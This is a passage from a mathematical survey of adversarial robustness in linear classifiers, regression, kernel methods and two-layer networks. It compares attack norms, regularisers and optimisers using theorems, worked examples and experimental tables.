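The signal also has to be strong enough. The bound approaches $\eta$ if $\|\mu\|_2$ grows like $d^{\,b}$ with $b$ above 1/4 and at most 1/2, provided the radius is small enough. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled. With $b=0.3$ or $0.4$, both standard and robust error fell steadily towards 10% as they added features. With $b=0.2$, both errors fell and then rose. The theorem covers only finite attack exponents, but the experiments showed the same pattern for $\ell_2$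 and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Chen and colleagues caution that their results aren't directly comparable with those for a fixed ratio $n/d$. They also cite earlier experiments on real images in which overfitting made adversarially trained models less robust, so fitting wrong labels is harmless only for some kinds of data.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

Suggala and colleagues' objection to perturbations that change the true label applies to robust accuracy too. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a stricter attacker. They assume that the true label depends on a score $w^*\cdot x$ and allow only perturbations that leave this score unchanged. Such an attack can change the classifier's prediction if and only if

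$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\nu}\|w-\nu w^*\|_p\;\ge\;|w\cdot x| .$$

When an attacker must preserve the true score, the dual-norm distance from the weights to the line through the origin and $w^*$ replaces the dual norm of the weights. Suppose the true weights are $(1,-1)$ and the classifier has the earlier weights $(3,-4)$, which give the input $(1,0.5)$ a margin of 1. The dual norms for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks are 7, 5 and 4, and the corresponding distances are 1, 0.71 and 0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who must preserve the true score therefore needs a radius of 1, instead of 0.143, to reduce the margin to zero.

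If the sign of the true score determines the label, the stricter attacker is exactly as harmful as an ordinary one whose radius is smaller by the ratio of the distance to the dual norm. Learning weights closer to the true ones is therefore a second way to reduce vulnerability. At a fixed ratio $n/d$, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the error under these stricter attacks falls faster with more data than ordinary robust error. In their model, the error under stricter attacks doesn't reach zero at any finite ratio, because no method can recover the true weights perfectly from that much data.

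They also found higher robust errors under $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which they attribute to the geometry of the norms. At least part of the difference comes from their choice of radii. They match an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ with an $\ell_2$ radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which makes the $\ell_2$ attack stronger. For weights with Gaussian entries, the $\ell_2$ attack lowers the margin by about 25% more than the $\ell_\infty$ attack does.

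### Beyond equal Gaussian noise

Real data rarely have two classes of the same shape with equal, independent noise in every feature, and theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi allow unequal noise if $\mu$ points along one of the principal axes of the noise. Taheri and colleagues allow more general covariances. They also cover a model in which the inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution and each label is a possibly random function of a linear score.

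These results describe the end of training on a fixed dataset. Sabelli analyses stochastic gradient descent throughout training, for $\ell_2$ attacks on two Gaussian classes whose covariances may differ but must share the same principal axes. As the number of features grows, the adversarial risk during training approaches a curve given by a system of differential equations. Because each step uses a new example, the analysis doesn't cover models that memorise their training set.

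There is less evidence for non-Gaussian data, but it is encouraging. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes only sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution, up to a change of scale. Taheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that their exact predictions also hold for sub-Gaussian data, though they haven't proved it.

Earlier experiments on neural networks and real datasets, such as handwritten digits, found a similar pattern. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. These results support the broad pattern, but not the exact thresholds or percentages, which depend on the Gaussian model.

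## What if the regulariser, the optimiser or the test attack uses a different norm?

The attack norm used in training is rarely the only norm that matters. A practitioner may add a penalty in another norm, the optimiser has its own bias towards certain weights, and the test attacks may differ from the training attacks. These mismatches do little harm with a few features but can do a lot with thousands, because the $\ell_1$ norm of a vector with $d$ entries can be up to $\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm.

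### Fitting random labels

The gap between training and test performance depends on how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well the set can fit pure noise. Give each training example a random sign $\sigma_i$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and find the candidate $h$ whose outputs agree best with these signs. The complexity is the agreement averaged over all the random signs:

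$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_{h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

If no candidate can fit noise, a good fit to the real labels probably reflects a real pattern. When the loss is between 0 and 1 and its slope is at most 1, a standard theorem guarantees with 95% probability that every candidate's average loss on new data is at most its training loss plus $2\mathfrak R+4.1/\sqrt n$.

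In adversarial training, the outputs are the robust margins $m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. The attack therefore adds $-\varepsilon\|w\|_p\sum_i\sigma_i/n$ to the agreement. When most of the random signs happen to be negative, a candidate with a large dual norm fits them better, because it lowers all the robust margins together. The penalty works like an intercept that the learner can adjust. The sum of $n$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, and it is negative half the time, so

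$$\mathfrak R_{\text{robust}}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_{\text{standard}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\,\max_{w}\|w\|_p ,$$

where the maximum is over all the candidates. Vilucchio and colleagues use a bound of this form in their 2024 paper to compare regularisers. It suggests choosing a regulariser that keeps the dual norm small.

### How the number of features enters

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) analyses $\ell_\infty$ attacks on classifiers with $\|w\|_r\le W$. The dual norm is $\ell_1$, and the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights can be as large as $W d^{\,1-1/r}$. With 784 features, the factor $d^{\,1-1/r}$ is 1 for an $\ell_1$ limit on the weights, 28 for an $\ell_2$ limit and 784 for an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

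They also proved that the robust complexity is never below the standard one and is always at least a constant times $\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/r}/\sqrt n$. The dependence on dimension is therefore unavoidable except under an $\ell_1$ limit. For other attacks, Awasthi and colleagues found that the dimension factor disappears whenever $r\le p$.

Some measures of flexibility get worse under attack, but the VC dimension, an older measure that typically reflects the number of parameters, stays the same for linear classifiers. It does not account for the size of the weights, which the attacker exploits.

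Yin and colleagues tested the theory on linear classifiers for all ten handwritten digits. They used only 1,000 training images so that the gap between robust performance on the training and test sets would be easy to see. A stronger $\ell_1$ penalty reduced this gap. That is limited evidence for the theory, since a penalty strong enough to ruin the fit would also close the gap.

In a second experiment, they increased the number of pixels from 196 to 784 to 3,136 while keeping each image's $\ell_2$ norm the same, and the gap grew. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. A linear classifier then needs twice the $\ell_1$ norm to produce the same scores, so training on the enlarged images at radius $\varepsilon$ is the same problem as training on the originals at radius $2\varepsilon$. The extra pixels add no information or noise and matter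 only because they make the attack stronger.

Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound with a similar $\sqrt d$ term for neural networks constrained only by the product of their layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector). An $\ell_1$ penalty also reduced the gap in a four-layer network trained on the digits.

### Why the dual norm is not always the best regulariser

Despite these results, regularising with the dual norm may not always be best, because the limit $W$ also depends on $r$. The candidates include the true weights $w^*$ only if $W$ is at least $\|w^*\|_r$, and $\|w^*\|_1$ can be much larger than $\|w^*\|_2$.

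*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that the better choice depends on how many of the true weights $w^*$ and input features are nonzero. The table illustrates this for 10,000 features and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Every entry of $w^*$ and of the inputs is 0, 1 or −1. "Sparse" means that four entries are nonzero, and "dense" means that all of them are. The last two columns give the bound on the robust complexity, multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

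| True weights | Inputs | $\ell_1$ limit | $\ell_2$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $44{,}500+5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ | $10{,}000+5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |
| sparse | dense | $18+2\,\varepsilon$ | $200+100\,\varepsilon$ |
| dense | sparse | $44{,}500+5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ | $200+5{,}000\,\varepsilon$ |
| sparse | sparse | $18+2\,\varepsilon$ | $4+100\,\varepsilon$ |

If the true weights are dense, the $\ell_1$ limit has to be so loose that it offers no advantage against the attack, and the $\ell_2$ limit gives the smaller upper bound on the error at every radius. When both the weights and the inputs are sparse, the $\ell_2$ limit gives the smaller bound without an attack, but the $\ell_1$ limit does once the attack radius exceeds about 0.14. Upper bounds can only suggest which regulariser will have the lower error.

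### Exact errors for pairs of norms

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the errors themselves. They assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian, that a linear score determines the labels (possibly with noise), and that $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. The formulas cover attack norms with $q>1$, including $\ell_\infty$, and any regulariser that sums a convex penalty on each weight. The errors depend on the learned weights only through their alignment with the true weights, their $\ell_2$ norm and their dual norm.

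They compared $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ regularisers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, tuning the penalty strength separately for each. They also ran simulations with 1,000 features alongside the formulas. The $\ell_1$ regulariser had the lowest robust error when data were scarce, but it beat $\ell_2$ only at small $n/d$ and large attack radii.

The advantage comes from the boundary error, the share of inputs that are classified correctly until the attacker changes them. As $n/d$ approaches zero, the boundary error vanishes for the $\ell_1$ regulariser but not for the other two. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, measured in standard deviations of the score. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is 1 for a classifier that uses one feature and about 25 for one with 1,000 Gaussian weights. With very little data, every classifier is close to guessing on unaltered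 inputs, so differences in error under attack come mostly from this ratio.

An extra $\ell_1$ penalty helps even when the attack already supplies one, because the extra penalty persists after the model fits its training examples robustly. The attack's penalty is inside the loss, so it fades at that point, which is easy to reach when examples are scarce.

Vilucchio and colleagues expect $\ell_2$ to be the better regulariser when there is no attack, because the data are Gaussian. Gaussian inputs with equal variance look the same in every direction. If the true weights are Gaussian too, no direction is more likely than any other, and an $\ell_2$ penalty treats all directions equally. An $\ell_1$ penalty favours directions close to the axes, so it discards features that carry signal. As the attack radius grows, avoiding a large $\ell_1$ norm becomes worth some loss of signal. At $n=d$, the best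 exponent $r$ for an $\ell_r$ penalty moved smoothly from 2 (ridge) to 1 (lasso) as the radius increased.

Vilucchio and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the dual norm when the attacker can change some features more easily than others. Suppose the attack norm is $\sqrt{v_1^2+100\,v_2^2}$, so that the attacker can change the first feature ten times as much as the second. The dual norm is $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2/100}$, which penalises weight on the first feature more heavily. In their simulations with attack norms of this kind, regularising with the dual norm gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the attack radius.

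### A ridge penalty that makes the weights sparser

Regularisation usually helps by stopping a model from fitting noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that it also helps in adversarial training when every label is correct. In their classification problem, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the label is the sign of the first feature. They trained logistic regression against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.1, with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features.

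Without regularisation, gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ robust margin. Donhauser and colleagues found that adding a ridge penalty or stopping early gave lower standard and robust error than this classifier. As they weakened the ridge penalty, both test errors kept rising long after the model had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. They also derived the exact errors in the limit of many features and found the same benefit from regularisation.

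The attack may itself add noise to this problem, because an attack of radius 0.1 can push an input across the true boundary if the input's first feature is within 0.1 of zero. This happens for about 8% of inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, and the results were similar.

Ridge helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks even though it penalises the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights rather than the $\ell_1$ norm that corresponds to those attacks. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that ridge helps by making the classifier sparser, and in their simulations the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ closely tracked the robust error. A strong ridge penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the logistic loss nearly linear. Training then behaves like the simplified learner in the previous section and maximises the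 average robust margin instead of the smallest one.

We can work out the effect in their example, where the attack moves each entry of the average $\bar z$ towards zero by 0.1. The first entry of $\bar z$ is about 0.80. The others are due to chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so only about 12 of the 7,999 exceed 0.1 in absolute value, and only slightly. The resulting classifier relies almost entirely on the first feature and misclassifies only about 2% of unaltered inputs. The max-margin classifier, however, must have a good margin on every example. With 8,000 features the examples are nearly perpendicular, so this requires weight on many irrelevant features.

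Donhauser and colleagues lowered the robust error of an unregularised classifier by flipping enough training labels to make robust separation impossible, which kept training from reaching the max-margin solution. They don't recommend this, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

They found the same benefit in noiseless linear regression with ordinary training and $\ell_2$ attacks at test time. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, the true weights have length 1, and we multiply the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator by a factor $c$. Its mean squared error on new data is lowest at $c=1$, where it equals 0.50. The error is almost flat near this minimum, so shrinking the weights slightly barely raises the error on unaltered inputs, but it reduces the attack's effect in proportion. At an attack radius of 0.4, with perturbations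 that leave the true response unchanged, shrinking the weights by a quarter lowers the robust error from 0.77 to 0.73 and raises the error on unaltered inputs only to 0.53.

### Optimisers with their own norm

Gradient descent adds a preference for weights with a small $\ell_2$ norm to the preference created by the attack. It is a form of steepest descent. At each step, steepest descent in a norm $\ell_s$ picks the update that lowers the loss fastest among those with an $\ell_s$ norm of at most 1. With $s=2$ this is gradient descent. With $s=1$ it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With $s=\infty$ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. If the gradient is $(3,-4)$, gradient descent moves the weights along $(-0.6,0.8)$, coordinate descent along $(0,1)$ and sign descent along $(-1,1)$. An attacker with the same norm solves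 the same problem for the inputs instead of the weights.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved what this does to adversarial training with the exponential loss. If the data are robustly separable and the steps are infinitesimally small, then from any starting point

$$\frac{\min_i m_i(w)-\varepsilon\|w\|_p}{\|w\|_s}\;\longrightarrow\;\max_{v\ne0}\ \frac{\min_i m_i(v)-\varepsilon\|v\|_p}{\|v\|_s}.$$

In other words, the weights approach the direction of the classifier with the smallest $\ell_s$ norm among those whose robust margins are all at least 1. Let $\gamma$ be the maximum on the right. As with gradient descent, training in effect maximises the ordinary margin relative to a mixture of two norms, $\gamma\|w\|_s+\varepsilon\|w\|_p$. If the optimiser's norm is the dual norm ($s=p$), the mixture contains only one norm, and the attack does not change the direction.

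The table shows how much the optimisers can differ on the two-point dataset from earlier, $(1/2,1/4)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, both with label $+1$. Each entry is the second weight divided by the first in the limit of long training under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
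| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coordinate descent finds the sparse classifier without any help from the attack. Sign descent gives both features equal weight until the radius passes 0.25, then switches. Above that radius the optimisers agree. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this happens in general as the radius approaches the largest value the data allow. (A tie between equally robust directions is an exception.)

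Rewriting the model has a similar effect to changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues replace each weight $w_j$ with $a_j^2-b_j^2$ and run gradient descent on $a$ and $b$. This "diagonal network" can represent the same classifiers as the original model. But the smallest value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$ that produces a given $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a bias towards small $\ell_2$ norms in $a$ and $b$ becomes a bias towards small $\ell_1$ norms in $w$. They prove only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the minimum, although they believe that it reaches the minimum itself.

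### How much the optimiser matters in practice

Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and the diagonal network on synthetic data under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For each training set, they found the largest attack radius at which a classifier could still reach perfect robust training accuracy, then trained at smaller radii.

When the true weights and the inputs were both dense, the three methods generalised about equally well without an attack. Under attack, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was much larger for gradient descent than for the other two, by more than 20 percentage points when examples were few. The complexity bounds predicted no advantage for $\ell_1$ methods here, so the bounds were too pessimistic for those methods. With only four nonzero true weights, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already generalised better than gradient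 descent in ordinary training, and the attack increased their advantage. With dense true weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did no better than gradient descent, which is consistent with the bounds.

The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using gradient descent and sign descent. Without an attack, the choice of optimiser hardly mattered. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on the test set, averaged over three runs. Robust test error also rose late in training with gradient descent, but not with sign descent. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent was better than sign descent, and the gap grew with larger radii and fewer examples.

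In a linear model, sign descent tends towards equal weights, the worst pattern against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Its success in the one-hidden-layer network shows that the solution an optimiser tends towards in a linear model is a poor guide to the one it tends towards in a network. In both the linear and network experiments, the choice of optimiser mattered more under attack than without one.

### When the test attack differs from the training attack

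The example with class means $\pm(0.9,0.8,0.3,0.2)$ and equal Gaussian noise shows what happens when the test attack uses a different norm from the one the weights were optimised for. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of the best robust weights for one attack norm against all three attacks, with a radius of 0.3 throughout.

| Weights chosen for | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
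|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 83.1% | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| $\ell_1$ attacks | 83.0% | 76.2% | 85.4% |

The matching weights are always best, but with four features the wrong choice costs about two percentage points at most.

The difference can be much larger with more features. If a linear classifier with $d$ features withstands every $\ell_2$ attack up to some radius on an example, it is guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to a radius $\sqrt d$ times smaller. With 784 pixels, robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1.4 guarantees robustness only to $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.05. The worst case occurs when all the weights have the same absolute value.

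Regression has a matching bound. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator, which is also what $\ell_2$ adversarial training returns at small radii. Their bound implies that an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ raises its root-mean-square error on new data by at most

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2 .$$

Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the bound is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, without the $\sqrt d$. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, the $\ell_\infty$ error stayed close to its upper bound. The interpolator spreads its weights over all the features, so its $\ell_1$ norm was about $0.8\sqrt d$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. Independent Gaussian weights would give nearly the same factor in place of 0.8, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$.

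### When more features make a model more fragile

Adding features increases the factor $\sqrt d$ but may also shrink $\|w\|_2$, so it doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable. For example, with 100 noiseless examples, independent features of variance 1 and true weights of length 1, the interpolator's $\ell_2$ norm is about $\sqrt{100/d}$. The table also shows the effect of dividing every input by $\sqrt d$, which keeps the typical $\ell_2$ norm of an input constant and multiplies the weights by $\sqrt d$.

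| | 1,000 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| $\Vert w\Vert_2$, original inputs | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| $\Vert w\Vert_1$, original inputs | 8 | 8 |
| $\Vert w\Vert_2$, inputs divided by $\sqrt d$ | 10 | 10 |
| $\Vert w\Vert_1$, inputs divided by $\sqrt d$ | 250 | 800 |

With the original inputs, extra features make the model more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks and leave its sensitivity to $\ell_\infty$ attacks unchanged. If the inputs are rescaled to keep their $\ell_2$ norm constant as the number of features $d$ grows, sensitivity to $\ell_\infty$ attacks grows like $\sqrt d$, because each feature gets smaller while the attacker can still change it by the same amount. Ribeiro and Schön point out that several influential examples of fragile high-dimensional models combine an $\ell_\infty$ attack with inputs of constant $\ell_2$ norm, and that this is often left unstated.

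Their example of this kind has a response $y$ with variance 1 and features that each equal $y/\sqrt d$ plus independent noise of variance $1/d$. Giving every feature the weight $1/\sqrt d$ averages out the noise, leaving a mean squared error of $1/d$. The $\ell_1$ norm of these weights is $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 features, the mean squared error is 0.0001, yet an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.01 can shift any prediction by 1, the standard deviation of the response.

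Ribeiro and Schön tested whether four training methods prevent this on data in which a few hidden variables generate all the features, again with inputs of constant $\ell_2$ norm. With ridge regression, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights kept growing as they added features, however strong the penalty. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks led to the same growth at small radii and set all the weights to zero at large radii. With lasso or $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, neither the $\ell_1$ norm nor the error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept growing.

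## Does the account carry over to neural networks?

A neural network has no single weight vector, but for small enough perturbations the gradient of its score plays that role. Adversarial training then acts roughly like a penalty on the dual norm of this gradient, which varies with the input. The approximation worsens as the attack radius grows, and with more than two classes the exact formula fails even for linear models. Experiments on image classifiers support the linear account's prediction that training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks makes the gradients sparser, though only modestly, while training against $\ell_2$ attacks does not.

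### The gradient takes the place of the weights

Let $f(x)$ be a network's score for the input $x$, so that the margin is $m=y\,f(x)$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For a small perturbation,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta .$$

For a linear classifier the gradient is $w$ and the approximation is exact. For a network, Hölder's inequality gives the same result as before with $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$, so the worst-case loss is about $\ell\big(m-\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_p\big)$. Approximating the loss by a straight line as well gives the more common version,

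$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y f(x+\delta)\big)\;\approx\;\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,|\ell'(m)|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_p .$$

The last term is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient scales with the steepness of the loss, so the penalty still shrinks on examples that the network classifies confidently.

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) uses this approximation to find the best small attack in each norm. The attacks have the same form as those for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights.

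The second approximation loses some accuracy even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ attack that lowers it by 0.7, the exact logistic loss is 0.554, but the straight-line approximation gives 0.502.

A small network shows how the penalty varies. Its score is $f(x)=3\max(0,x_1)-4\max(0,x_2)$. The two hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The table shows how far an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 can lower the score.

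| Input | Gradient | Fall predicted from the gradient | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(3,-4)$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $(1,\ -0.5)$ | $(3,\ 0)$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $(1,\ -0.05)$ | $(3,\ 0)$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $(-0.5,\ -0.05)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0.2 |

At the first input, the dual norm of the gradient is 7, 5 or 4, depending on the attack. At the second, it is 3 for all three attacks.

A ReLU network is linear within any region of the input space where the same units are active. If the ball of allowed perturbations fits inside one region, the gradient gives the exact robust margin. In the last two rows, the attacker crosses into a region where the second unit switches on. The last row also shows that a zero gradient doesn't make an input safe.

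In a smooth network, the error comes from curvature instead. Suppose the second derivative of the score in any direction is at most $h$ in absolute value throughout the ball. The error in the predicted margin is then at most $\tfrac12h\varepsilon^2$ for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but it can reach $\tfrac12hd\varepsilon^2$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because their perturbations can have an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 784 features, moving from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ at the same radius multiplies this error bound by 784 and the penalty by at most 28. The approximation can therefore become inaccurate at a much smaller radius for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

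### Why several classes break the exact formula

Softmax regression is the usual linear classifier for more than two classes. Each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and score $s_k=w_k\cdot x$. If the true class is $c$, the loss is $\log\big(1+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{s_k-s_c}\big)$, which depends on how far each wrong score lies below the right one. A perturbation changes each difference by $(w_k-w_c)\cdot\delta$. An attacker could raise any one of them by $\varepsilon\|w_k-w_c\|_p$, but usually needs a different perturbation for each, so

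$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{s_k-s_c+(w_k-w_c)\cdot\delta}\Big)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{s_k-s_c+\varepsilon\|w_k-w_c\|_p}\Big).$$

The two sides are equal with two classes because there is only one difference. With three or more classes, they are equal only if the same perturbation is worst for every wrong class.

In the earlier example, the wrong classes had weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and the right class had zero weights. At an input of zero, all three scores are zero and the loss is 1.099. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5 raises it to 1.551. The formula on the right gives 1.862, because it counts the largest possible increase in each wrong class's score. The gradient approximation gives 1.432, which is too low.

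The exact formula still holds for robust accuracy. To cause a mistake, the attacker needs only one wrong score to overtake the right one, so a linear classifier withstands every attack on an example exactly when $s_c-s_k>\varepsilon\|w_k-w_c\|_p$ for each wrong class $k$. The formula is also exact for a hinge loss that compares the right score only with the highest wrong one, for the same reason. It can fail for losses that add up contributions from several classes, and nearly all image classifiers use such losses.

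### Kernel methods as a middle case

A kernel method is linear in a long list of features $\phi(x)$ but nonlinear in the input $x$. The kernel is the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which the method can compute without writing out the features. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* studies an attacker that perturbs these features instead of the inputs, so the linear theory applies exactly. The worst-case squared error is $\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2$, where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. This is the same formula as for linear regression under $\ell_2$ attacks.

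A real attacker can change only the input, and most perturbations of the features don't correspond to any input. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the damage from a set of input perturbations, and the kernel determines that set. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 minus twice the kernel. A feature radius of $\varepsilon$ (below $\sqrt2$) then covers all input perturbations with

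$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}} .$$

For the Laplacian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_1}$, a feature-space ball of radius $\varepsilon$ covers $\ell_1$ perturbations up to $\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}$. The printed formulas omit the square on $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=1$ and a feature radius of 0.1, the limits are 0.071 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.005 in the $\ell_1$ norm. In this approach, the practitioner's choice of kernel fixes both the input attacks and the penalty.

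The paper uses abalone data to compare attacks on features with attacks on inputs. The table gives test $R^2$, which is negative when a model predicts worse than a constant would.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, radius 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks on inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks on inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
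| attacks on features, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| attacks on features, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Training against attacks on the inputs hardly improved on ridge regression, whichever norm limited the attacker. The researchers suspect that training against attacks on features is an easier optimisation problem. If so, we can infer little about the norms themselves from the small difference between the two input norms.

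Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, keep the attack on the inputs and use the gradient approximation. For the logistic loss, they replace the steepness $|\ell'(m)|$ with its largest value, 1, and add $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ to the loss on each example. This makes the problem convex but moves the penalty outside the loss, so it no longer fades on examples that the classifier gets right with high confidence. For several classes, their penalty is $2\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any class's gradient. In the three-class example, this penalty would give a loss of 3.099, twice the true worst-case loss.

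The approximation requires a twice-differentiable kernel, such as the Gaussian. An ordinary kernel method has one coefficient per training example, but this one adds another for every feature of every example, because the penalty depends on gradients at the training points. Training this way made kernel logistic regression more robust.

Yadav and colleagues found kernel methods surprisingly robust even without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. Kernel logistic regression was less accurate than almost all the other models on unaltered images, but the result shows that the choice of model can matter as much as adversarial training.

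Some models in these comparisons were less robust than they appeared. For models that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features, gradient-based attacks left accuracy much higher than attacks that only query the model's outputs did. The gradient-based attacks missed the weakness because the gradient was small or misleading, much as in the last row of the tiny network's table.

### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

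The gradient approximation describes the penalty on a fixed network, but it doesn't predict which network training will produce. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) work this out for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of unlimited data and width.

They label the two classes 0 and 1 and minimise

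$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1n\sum_i D_\varepsilon(x_i)+\lambda R .$$

Here $D_\varepsilon(x_i)$ is the furthest an attacker can move the network's output in the wrong direction, and $R$ is weight decay on all the weights but not the biases. For a linear model, $D_\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_p$, so this objective puts the penalty outside the loss.

The objective matches adversarial training for the absolute loss $|f(x)-y|$ when all outputs lie between 0 and 1, because moving an output one unit in the wrong direction then adds one unit of loss. The match still holds if the outputs can only be 0 or 1, in which case the average absolute loss is the share of wrong answers. The networks in the theorem have unrestricted outputs, and practitioners normally train with the logistic loss or its multiclass version. For these networks and losses, the objective is a variant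 of adversarial training.

The theorem lets the number of examples $n$ and the number of hidden units $m$ grow while the radius shrinks. The radius must shrink more slowly than both $1/\sqrt m$ and $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and the weight-decay coefficient must shrink at the same rate as the radius. For example, with as many hidden units as examples, both can equal $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. With probability 1, some subsequence of the minimisers then converges to a function that achieves the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, has the smallest value of

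$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_p+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

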